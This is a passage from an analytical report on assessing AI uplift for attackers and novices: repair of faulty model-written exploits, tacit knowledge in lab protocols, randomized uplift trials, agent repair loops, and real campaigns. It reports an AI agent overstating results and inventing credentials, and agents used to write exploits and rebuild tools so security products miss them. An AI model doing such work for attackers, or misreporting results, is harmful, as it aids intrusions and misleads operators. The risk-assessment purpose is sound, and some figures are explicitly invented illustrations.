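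Their conclusion supports treating generated malware as unfinished, but an assessor can't use it to judge how much work remains, because they did not time the repair or ask a beginner to attempt it. They also write that people who can't program can now build "somewhat functional" code. Models have improved since their experiment, and half of those Forescout tested could write a simple exploit unaided, so a 2025 judgment about whether an expert is needed may no longer hold for simple tools.

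### What attackers and amateurs have managed

Early in 2026 Amazon's security researchers found a server on which an attacker had left plans, victims' data and the source code of tools open to anyone. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or very small group who gained access to more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. They spoke Russian, wanted money and had low to medium technical skill. They used at least two commercial AI services to produce plans, commands and programs.

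The attackers got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. They mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to AWS, they could not compile custom exploits, debug failed attempts to exploit a flaw, or find another approach when a standard one didn't work. Their own programs worked but broke in unusual conditions.

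This attacker looks like the student with the faulty shop program, and his is the clearest published case of an attacker who had a model's help and still could not repair the code. But some of his failures had nothing to do with repair. The attackers' notes record targets that had already installed the fix, connections that were closed, and flaws that did not exist in the victim's version of the software. An expert could not have made those exploits work by correcting the code, although he might have seen sooner that they would fail.

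The attackers still did serious damage. They broke into several organizations' central systems for managing user accounts, copied whole databases of passwords and went after backups, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files for ransom. When a target was well defended, they moved on to an easier one.

An attacker whose program fails can try other targets instead of repairing it, and a laboratory test with a single target misses this. Suppose the shop program works against one shop in fifty. A student who tries it on 1,000 shops gets into about 20 without correcting a line. When assessing the risk from unskilled attackers, an assessor should therefore ask how many real systems the program already works against, as well as how hard it is to repair.

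Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a case involving more capable criminals, in which prominent cybercrime groups planned a mass attack using a zero-day exploit. Such an exploit targets a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. This one bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the code.

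Even this exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Google also said its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. Neither account says whether a model or a person introduced the errors, or whether the criminals had already repaired an earlier version.

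Greg Otto is a cybersecurity reporter who describes himself as better with words than code. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), he tells how he found, tested and reported a real flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and more than 40,000 sites had the add-on installed. At first he followed the model's directions without understanding the terms it used.

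Otto's success shows that a person with very little technical skill can now use a model's advice to reach a correct result, at least for some flaws. But he had advantages over the student, because he knew the industry and one of the models helped him pick a kind of software where a beginner had a fair chance. He also wrote an article because he succeeded, and reporters who tried the same thing and found nothing would be less likely to publish.

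Otto had to produce a report, which a specialist service confirmed within 24 hours, supplying some of the expertise he lacked. In a separate project, researchers used AI to find more than 300 flaws in WordPress add-ons and needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each one by hand, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). An attacker can't send an exploit to a verification service but can run it to see whether it works. The flaw Otto reported could be exploited only by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes, so an attacker would still have had to build the trick and get an administrator to fall for it.

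None of these cases shows an expert repairing a model's broken exploit and using it against a real target. Google's report comes closest, describing a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Other groups combined AI agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which Google's analysts thought suggested an interest in making AI-written code more reliable before using it. Repair by skilled attackers would look like this from outside, but the analysts don't report a particular exploit that failed or how anyone fixed it.

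In a better-documented case involving an expert, the model's exploit needed no such repair. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber directed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for flaws in WordPress itself. The model found one and built a complete exploit within ten hours. Kues said no researcher could have done so in that time without AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. He also said the model wrote the later part of the exploit in perhaps four hours and he needed much longer to understand it, according to Security.NL's *Onderzoeker*.

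His remark suggests that an expert may not always be able to correct a model's mistake in an hour. An expert can repair a program quickly when it does something he already understands. If the model's WordPress code had contained an error halfway through, Kues might have had to spend many hours learning how the code was meant to work before he could look for the error. As models write more complex attacks, it may become less safe to assume that an expert could fix the code, and an assessor would do better to have an expert try.

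### Why recorded attacks mislead

Recorded cases are weak evidence that AI-written attack code is usually poor or that the people who use it can't improve it. Investigators recognize such code by signs that a careful person removes, so the records would look much the same even if skilled attackers were repairing it all the time.

AWS concluded that the attackers' programs were AI-written partly because their comments only repeated function names and more effort had gone into formatting than functionality. It called the programs' fragility typical of generated code that nobody had refined. In the zero-day case, Google pointed to textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. An experienced programmer would probably remove these signs while working on the file, and someone trying to hide their methods certainly would.

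Suppose attackers use 100 AI-written exploits, 50 unchanged and 50 repaired by an expert. If investigators recognize AI's part in 80% of the unchanged exploits and 10% of the repaired ones, they would identify 40 unchanged exploits and 5 repaired ones. Unchanged exploits would then make up about 89% of the known AI-written exploits, although they are only half of those used.

The features that reveal AI's part in a program may have no effect on whether it works, as with the comments and invented score in Google's case. An expert in a hurry might correct one faulty line and leave every comment in place. Investigators would then recognize AI's part but not the repair, because they usually have only the final file and can't compare it with what the model first wrote. Clean code doesn't prove that an expert cleaned it either, since the attacker could have asked the model to do so.

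Investigators are also more likely to catch careless people. Amazon's researchers learned so much about the firewall attackers because they left their files publicly accessible. A group skilled enough to repair exploits can probably also protect its server.

Asking people whether they used AI gives very different results from examining their code, at least among those who report flaws legitimately. The security company Wordfence pays researchers who report flaws in WordPress add-ons, and it began asking them about AI in late November 2025. The share of reports involving AI rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by April 2026, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Criminals don't fill in such forms, but companies that provide AI models can see more because their records may hold both the first faulty program and the user's later questions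 about it. They still can't see corrections the user made by hand.

Recorded attacks can show that something happens, such as a low-skilled attacker reaching 600 firewalls, but an assessor can't use them to work out what proportion of attackers can repair a model's output. If no repair by an expert has been documented, that is weak evidence that experts don't make such repairs.

### A trial that isolates repair

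To measure repair directly, researchers would have to give people a faulty program and see what they do with it. They would recruit novices, intermediates and experts, and randomly assign people at each level to one of three conditions.

The first group gets the task and ordinary tools, such as search engines and public software, but no AI. Everyone in the second group also gets the same faulty program, which a model wrote earlier, but can't use the model. The third group gets that program too and can ask the model about it. All participants have the same time limit, and they succeed if their program works against a test copy of the target.

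If A, B and C are the shares of each group that succeed, the total gain divides into two parts:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The faulty program adds B − A by itself, and the model's help with the repair adds C − B. The following results are invented.

| Skill level | A: no AI | B: faulty program only | C: faulty program and model | Gain from the program | Further gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
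| Novice | 5% | 6% | 30% | 1 point | 24 points |
| Intermediate | 20% | 45% | 65% | 25 points | 20 points |
| Expert | 90% | 95% | 95% | 5 points | 0 points |

With these numbers, the faulty file is almost useless to a novice unless he can go back to the model. A safeguard that cut him off after the first answer would remove most of his gain, but an intermediate attacker would keep more than half of his because he can do much of the repair himself. Nearly all experts succeed in every condition, so the researchers would have to compare how long they take.

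The choice of faulty programs could decide the result, because almost everyone would look capable of repair if the only program had a mistyped line. Before they know how participants will do, the researchers should draw several programs at random from a model's real failures, including some that nobody can repair. They should also mix in a few programs that already work, so that participants have to work out whether there is a fault, as a real user would. As in the university competition, the target software should be new, so that the group without AI can't download a finished exploit.

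People in the third group might ignore the faulty program and ask the model for another one. C − B would then include the value of starting again as well as the value of repair. The researchers could separate the two by recording which participants kept the original program, or by adding a fourth group that has the model but no program to start from.

Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 48%, the same 18-point increase that RAND observed for novices. Testing three conditions at three skill levels would take nine groups, or roughly 1,000 people. A third of them would have to be experts, whose time is scarce.

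A crossover design needs fewer people because each person works under more than one condition and can be compared with himself. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of developers repairing security flaws with and without AI help, uses this design and aims for 60 participants. In a repair trial, each participant would need a different program for each condition, because he would remember the faults he had already found. The researchers would also have to vary the order of the conditions, because people get better with practice.

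*Helpful or Harmful?* studies defense and excludes from its analysis anyone who fails both of its training exercises. This is sensible in a study of working developers, but in a trial of attack code it would remove people like the student, whose failure is part of what the trial has to measure.

No published trial appears to have given people the same faulty attack code and compared them with a randomized group without AI. RAND randomized people to work with or without AI, but gave nobody a set faulty program to repair. Tang and colleagues recorded how people handled a model's faulty code, but each person's code was different and there was no randomized group without AI. Forescout tested models with human help one year and without it the next, but the models were different. RAND's design would be the easiest to extend. Adding a third group, given a model's failed attempt at the same attack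 chain but no access to the model, would show how much the failed attempt helped.

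## Laboratory protocols that need hands-on adjustment

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. When an AI model writes one, a person still has to do all the work by hand, so it is closer to advice than the shop program was. But a protocol can have one wrong instruction among many right ones, just as a program can have one faulty line, and the user has to find and correct it.

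### Why failed experiments are hard to learn from

An attacker can test a repaired program by running it, but someone following a faulty protocol may wait days for a result and use up materials on every attempt. Zitnik (2026) makes the same comparison for legitimate research in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Checking a candidate answer in mathematics or programming takes almost no time or money, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

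The lack of information about what went wrong may hinder repair more than the delay does. A program often stops near the faulty line, but an experiment may fail without showing whether the cause was the instructions, the materials, the equipment or the person's technique.

Suppose a protocol has ten steps, and a student has an alternative for each but can see only whether the whole procedure worked. If one step is wrong, he will find it in at most ten trials by changing one step at a time. If two are wrong, correcting only one produces the same failure, so he can't tell that the correction was right. He might have to try all 45 possible pairs, which would take most of a year at a week per trial. An experienced scientist would check the work partway through and often recognize which stage had gone wrong.

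Even when the student knows what is wrong, he may not be able to correct it. He can read in a protocol that a sample must be handled gently, but he may have to ruin several samples to learn how gentle to be.

### Tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of know-how by following laboratories that were trying to copy a newly designed laser. Every scientist who built one had learned something essential through personal contact. No one succeeded using written sources alone or by learning from a go-between who had not built the laser.

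An AI model is a go-between of that kind, since it passes on what others have written about laboratory work without having done any. The comparison isn't exact, because a model draws on far more written material than Collins's go-betweens had and can answer questions during the work.

Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge (Collins, 2000, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*). According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), the failures in Britain and the United States led to mistrust of the Russian result. Even professional physicists could not easily tell whether the claim was wrong or their own technique was lacking.

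Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that assessments of biological weapons threats paid too much attention to materials and published information and too little to the skills of people and teams. Ouagrham-Gormley compared past weapons programs and found that money and documents did not make up for missing expertise or poor organization.

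These histories are good evidence that documents alone were not enough, but weaker evidence about someone who can show a model a photograph of his failed experiment and ask what went wrong, because nobody in those programs could do that. People already disputed the importance of tacit knowledge before such models existed, and Nature called it "moot" in 2014.

### Substitutes for hands-on skill

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers, but also cites an analysis arguing that such assessments overstate the barrier. People who think the barrier is weakening point to better troubleshooting advice, video, automation and laboratories for hire.

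The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now give tailored advice in real time through video and audio, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a test in which each question pairs an image with the kind of text a novice might write when stuck. Until 2025, the models' answers were far worse than those of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models beat the experts for the first time, on tasks where the experts had scored between 42% and 64%.

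That removes part of the difficulty Collins described, since a reader can't get feedback on his work from a published account. But the student still has to notice that something looks odd, photograph the right thing and carry out the advice with his own hands.

Automation can replace hands-on laboratory work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory in Boston carried them out. Over six months, the project made a protein 40% more cheaply than the previous record. People chose the problem and set limits on what the model could try. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the staff improved two of the materials at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the model.

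With the robots, the person designing the experiments didn't need manual skill, but the project still depended on a company with experienced staff. A contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, also replaces the customer's skill. In both cases, employees can ask what the work is for. An assessor who expects a malicious novice to rely on either one should therefore count gaining access as part of the remaining work.

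### Grading written protocols

Assessors rarely carry out the protocols that models write, because doing so is slow and can be dangerous. They grade the text instead. The UK AI Security Institute has AI models grade protocols on a ten-point scale, on which any score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. To check the scale, the Institute had a selection of protocols tested in a laboratory. It reports that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

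The result of a laboratory check of this kind depends on who does it. An experienced scientist may correct a small fault out of habit, without noticing the departure from the instructions, and this makes the protocol look better than it is.

The Institute also compared protocols written by people without a scientific background, who had either a model or only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the model group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

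The April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a trial in which graders counted fatal errors separately. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. The 96-point grading rubric included 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail.

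| Group | Protocols | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a further six biologists who had only the internet. No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four in theirs.

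These groups are small, so part of Mythos Preview's advantage may be due to chance. The biologists with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer fatal errors than those with Opus 4.6, possibly because they had four days to complete the task instead of three.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Even at an average of 1.8, most protocols could still fail. If each of the 18 errors had an independent 10% chance of occurring, only 15% of protocols would avoid all of them. At the observed average of 4.3, only 0.7% would. The errors are probably not independent, because a careful writer avoids many of them at once, but the calculation shows why the average can fall a long way before many protocols have no critical failures.

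The count also assumes that someone follows the text exactly and, like partial credit, doesn't show how hard the remaining corrections would be. A scale that Anthropic used in a separate exercise comes closer to measuring that difficulty. More than a dozen experts worked with the model on plans for causing mass casualties and rated each plan's feasibility from 0 to 3. A plan scored 1 if its gaps required substantial outside expertise, 2 if only narrow gaps remained, and 3 if a motivated expert could carry it out without significant changes.

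Most of the experts reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, but Anthropic says that closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. An assessor should therefore rate the size of a gap in the text separately from the skill needed to close it.

### Testing troubleshooting advice

Since most protocols need correcting, assessors also test how well models diagnose failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests. For three, OpenAI's threshold for concern is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts beat. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

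| Test | Task | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem, sometimes shown in an image | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | Explain how to fix a common published protocol that contains a gross error | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
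| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | Choose answers that people mostly learn by doing the work or from others in the field | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Find and fix errors in unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on the score, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. On the tacit knowledge test, the two scores imply that Astra answered 44 of the 60 questions and got 38 right, or 86%. If the refused questions were not much harder than the others, Astra's score on the whole test would also be above the 80% threshold.

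Astra passes three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct. It fails the fourth, on published protocols with gross errors, which might seem the easiest. Whether a model "beats experts" at troubleshooting therefore depends on the questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports that every frontier model it tests now outperforms experts on the institute's own troubleshooting questions, and that the best models score almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

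OpenAI is considering retiring two of its tests because models may have reached the highest scores the tests allow. It also says laboratory studies could change its conclusion that Astra might meaningfully help novices create known threats.

A high score on these tests does not show that a model can help a novice, because experts wrote most of the questions. They knew what had gone wrong and could describe the failure in the right terms, with the relevant details. A novice has to work out which details matter and describe the failure himself. His procedure may also have two faults, in which case correct advice about one will appear not to work.

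Scores on the first test in the table suggest that a model's usefulness depends on its user. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), experts averaged 22%, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap, but they probably also lost correct answers by asking the wrong question or not recognizing a good reply.

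### A trial with 153 novices

None of these tests requires laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" for gains in what people can do at the bench, rather than what they know, and describes a small pilot study with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

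The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together stood in for virology work that could be misused, and three of these tasks formed the core sequence.

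Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to groups. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

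Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. Both groups completed it far less often than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected.

| Share completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

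The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, Active Site combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. The model estimated that people using AI were 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, this means about 43% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 22% to 79%. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval is also compatible with slight harm, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports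 some confidence that there was no large effect.

People with models got further than the internet-only group, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and they finished about six days sooner. A partial-credit score would have shown a benefit from AI that the completion rate did not. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but eight weeks of data can't establish it.

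The same people would probably have done much better on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked with models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. They were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 shows that an assessor can't use a gain on written tasks to estimate the gain in a laboratory. It doesn't measure how much harder it is to complete the work than to write a good answer, because the two studies used different tasks.

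#### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some of the trial's results suggest that tacit knowledge may not be what stopped the novices. The researchers had expected one core task to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge, yet 55.3% completed it without a model. On another task, the models had to work out which materials the person needed. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than people without them, but the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates because the models often gave wrong answers.

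Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and also found that the models often gave wrong advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

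Better advice from newer models could help novices do noticeably better if bad advice caused a large share of the failures in the trial, but it would help little if the main problem was clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than those in the trial. However, they did not have novices repeat the work with the newer models, so we don't know how many more would finish.

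#### What the trial leaves open

The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, so trials like this one may underestimate how much models could help a more practiced user.

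It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped. For the one task they analyzed, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute says novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed, but it has not published figures. Persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, so neither finding shows whether asking more questions helps.

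There is a larger gap in the evidence on trained users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but almost all participants had very little experience, so the trial was very unlikely to detect such a difference.

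Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The low completion rates therefore don't show that 5% of novices could complete the whole project outside the trial.

No later randomized laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Its author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper written tests still predict anything, and says trials with experts will be harder to design.

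### Grading faults that the user cannot see

A count of critical errors treats them all alike. But a person can correct an obvious error before he starts, whereas one he can't see may cost him weeks and leave him no wiser. A simple formula for his chance of success takes this into account:

P = s × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here s is the chance that the attacker could carry out a correct protocol, and each r is the chance that he finds and corrects one of the n fatal faults in the text. In the invented example below, s is 80% for an expert and 30% for a novice. An expert corrects 95% of obvious faults and 80% of subtle ones. A novice corrects 80% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones.

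| Protocol | Expert's chance of success | Novice's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Four obvious faults | 65% | 12% |
| Two subtle faults | 51% | 0.3% |
| No faults | 80% | 30% |

The protocol with two faults is about 40 times worse for the novice than the one with four, even though it has fewer errors. An assessor should therefore grade a protocol separately for each level of user, and record both the number of faults and who would be likely to notice each one. A protocol with a few subtle faults should get a low grade for novices, however well it scores on the rest of the rubric, and a much higher grade for people with the training to spot them.

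Errors in model-written protocols may well be hard to see. Experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, and that it tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. Several found it most helpful in areas they knew least about, though one warned that this might be partly because experts don't recognize errors outside their own field.

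Assessors can measure how visible a protocol's faults are without laboratory work. They could give people at each skill level a harmless protocol with known faults and ask them to mark whatever they would change. They should also count the correct steps that people mark, because a novice who distrusts every step will find the faults but spoil the procedure.

The novice's low grade may not last. In the example, removing the two subtle faults raises the expert's chance from 51% to 80% and the novice's a hundredfold, from 0.3% to 30%. A small improvement in a model's accuracy could therefore matter most to users who had gained least from the model before. A novice can also keep a faulty protocol and have a newer model check it, so assessors should repeat the grading when better models come out and let the test users consult them.

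## Agents that repair and deploy their own outputs

In most studies so far, a person made the repairs, either by correcting the code directly or by pasting error messages into a chat and running whatever the model sent back. An AI agent can run programs and read the results itself, so the student with the faulty shop program may only need to start the agent and wait.

### The repair loop

Suppose an agent has a copy of the shop's software to practice on. It repeats a few steps:

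1. The agent writes a program.
2. It runs the program against the copy.
3. It reads the error message or other result.
4. It changes the program to remove the likely cause.
5. It runs the new version and returns to step 3, until the program works or the agent runs out of time or money.

Each new version makes use of the last failure, so the loop can succeed where repeated fresh attempts would keep making the same mistake. The chance of a working program within n rounds of repair is roughly:

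P = p + (1 − p) × f × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Here p is the chance that the first draft works, f is the share of faulty drafts that the agent can repair at all, and q is the chance that any one round repairs such a draft. The table compares two invented models, both with a q of 20%.

| | First draft works (p) | Faulty drafts it can repair (f) | Works within ten rounds (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 42% |
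| Model B | 5% | 80% | 73% |

A test of first drafts would make Model A look six times as good as Model B, but after ten rounds Model B is well ahead because it can repair most of its own mistakes. An assessor can therefore infer little from a failed first draft about what the agent would have produced in the end.

f depends on the feedback as well as the model. If the practice copy differs from the real shop in a way that matters, the program may pass every test on the copy and still fail against the shop. The agent may also misread a result and stop too early.

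In late 2025, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that models were good at single commands but still poor at keeping track of a large, unfamiliar system. When one approach failed, they often could not work out what to try next, and they relied on people to correct their course. But their success rate on Irregular's hardest private challenges had just risen from near zero to about 60% in a few months. The company warned against assuming the remaining limits would last, and most evidence from 2026 supports that warning.

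Failed attempts on a private copy of the software have little consequence for the attacker, but each one on the live shop may alert somebody. If each attempt has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does is about 40%. An attacker who can't get a copy may therefore have to stop the loop after a few rounds.

The loop works much less well for laboratory protocols, where each round is slow, unless the agent can direct a robotic laboratory like the one GPT-5 used.

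### Three conditions to test separately

Because the first draft and the final program can differ so much, an assessor should test the same model on the same tasks in three conditions. The success rates below for the shop program are invented.

| Condition | Who repairs the output | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no repair | Nobody | 10% |
| Repair through conversation | A person, who runs the program and tells the model what happened | Student 20%; experienced attacker 85% |
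| Repair by an agent with tools | The agent, which runs the program itself | 70% |

Testing a single output takes little effort and gives the assessor a set of faults to examine. It also reflects the situation of an attacker who has the file but can no longer use the model, perhaps because the provider closed his account. A conversation test has to include users at each skill level, because the result depends on what the user notices and tells the model.

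How well conversation works depends on what the user adds, so it isn't a halfway point between the other two conditions. In the university hacking competition, players typically ran the assistant's suggestion and pasted back the result within 23 seconds. An agent with tools does this itself, so it will probably do better than a user who adds nothing. An expert may do better than the agent, because an expert can see when a whole approach is hopeless and tell the assistant.

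The assessor has to set the agent's budget before the test and report it with the success rate, because the same agent could fail with a dollar to spend and succeed with twenty. He should also return the practice system to its original state before each run and record everything a person does during it, since some help, such as telling the agent where to look for a flaw, takes knowledge of security, while restarting a frozen program does not.

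### RAND's test of agents

RAND's trial with 157 people, described earlier, used chatbots. Almost nobody finished its harder attack chains, even with AI and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and using the models cost less than US$20 in total.

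The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They supervised the agents only lightly, to work around processes that had stopped responding. So on these challenges, an agent could supply nearly all the skill that most of the trial's participants had lacked.

It is tempting to read the two studies as a before and after, but several things changed between them.

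| | Trial with people | Test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| How the model worked | As a chatbot | As an agent that ran its own commands |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with researchers watching |
| Comparison | Randomly assigned group without AI | None |

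Better models, better tools or the removal of inexperienced users could each explain much of the difference. Refusals may also have contributed, since Aguirre and colleagues found that refusals made participants in the trial less efficient. So far RAND has results only for the 2025 models as chatbots and the 2026 models as agents. To separate the effect of better models from that of better tools, it would need to run the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots.

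Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attack tasks of this kind. This is plausible, but their test included no novices. The people watching the agents had already run a trial with the same challenges, so they knew each challenge had a solution and could probably tell a stuck process from a slow one. A novice might give up on a run that was about to succeed, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. RAND could check this by giving a few dozen novices the same agent and counting how many complete the challenges.

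One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This makes RAND's figures for time and cost slightly less reliable, because at least one run didn't start from the beginning. An attack that one agent abandons halfway may also leave behind something that another agent can use without knowing who started the work, so the attacker who benefits may not be the one who began it.

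The challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. RAND thinks models may soon solve everything in tests of this kind, and it recommends adding active defenders. Tests with defenders would be much more complex and expensive to build, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. They would also show how much less effective an agent's repair loop is when defenders can interrupt it.

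### What people still did in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of agents in a real operation. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, and it confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it.

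The group's operators chose the targets and approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. The agents did most of the work between these decisions, including writing and testing exploits. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, which involved copying a database, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

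Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, so the figure describes the agents' share of the activity but doesn't measure how much worse the operation would have gone without people. An operator who spends ten minutes working out that a result is false could contribute more than several hours of scanning.

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the operators lost to false results in total, and the minutes in its two examples don't include the work of building the system that divided tasks among the agents.

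Anthropic argued that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally organized. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that the same way of working had spread to criminals and lone individuals by August 2026, partly through software that anyone can download. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attackers are.

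In those later cases, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, had also automated a form of repair. Its agents tested whether security products could detect the group's tools and rebuilt any that the products detected. The people mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

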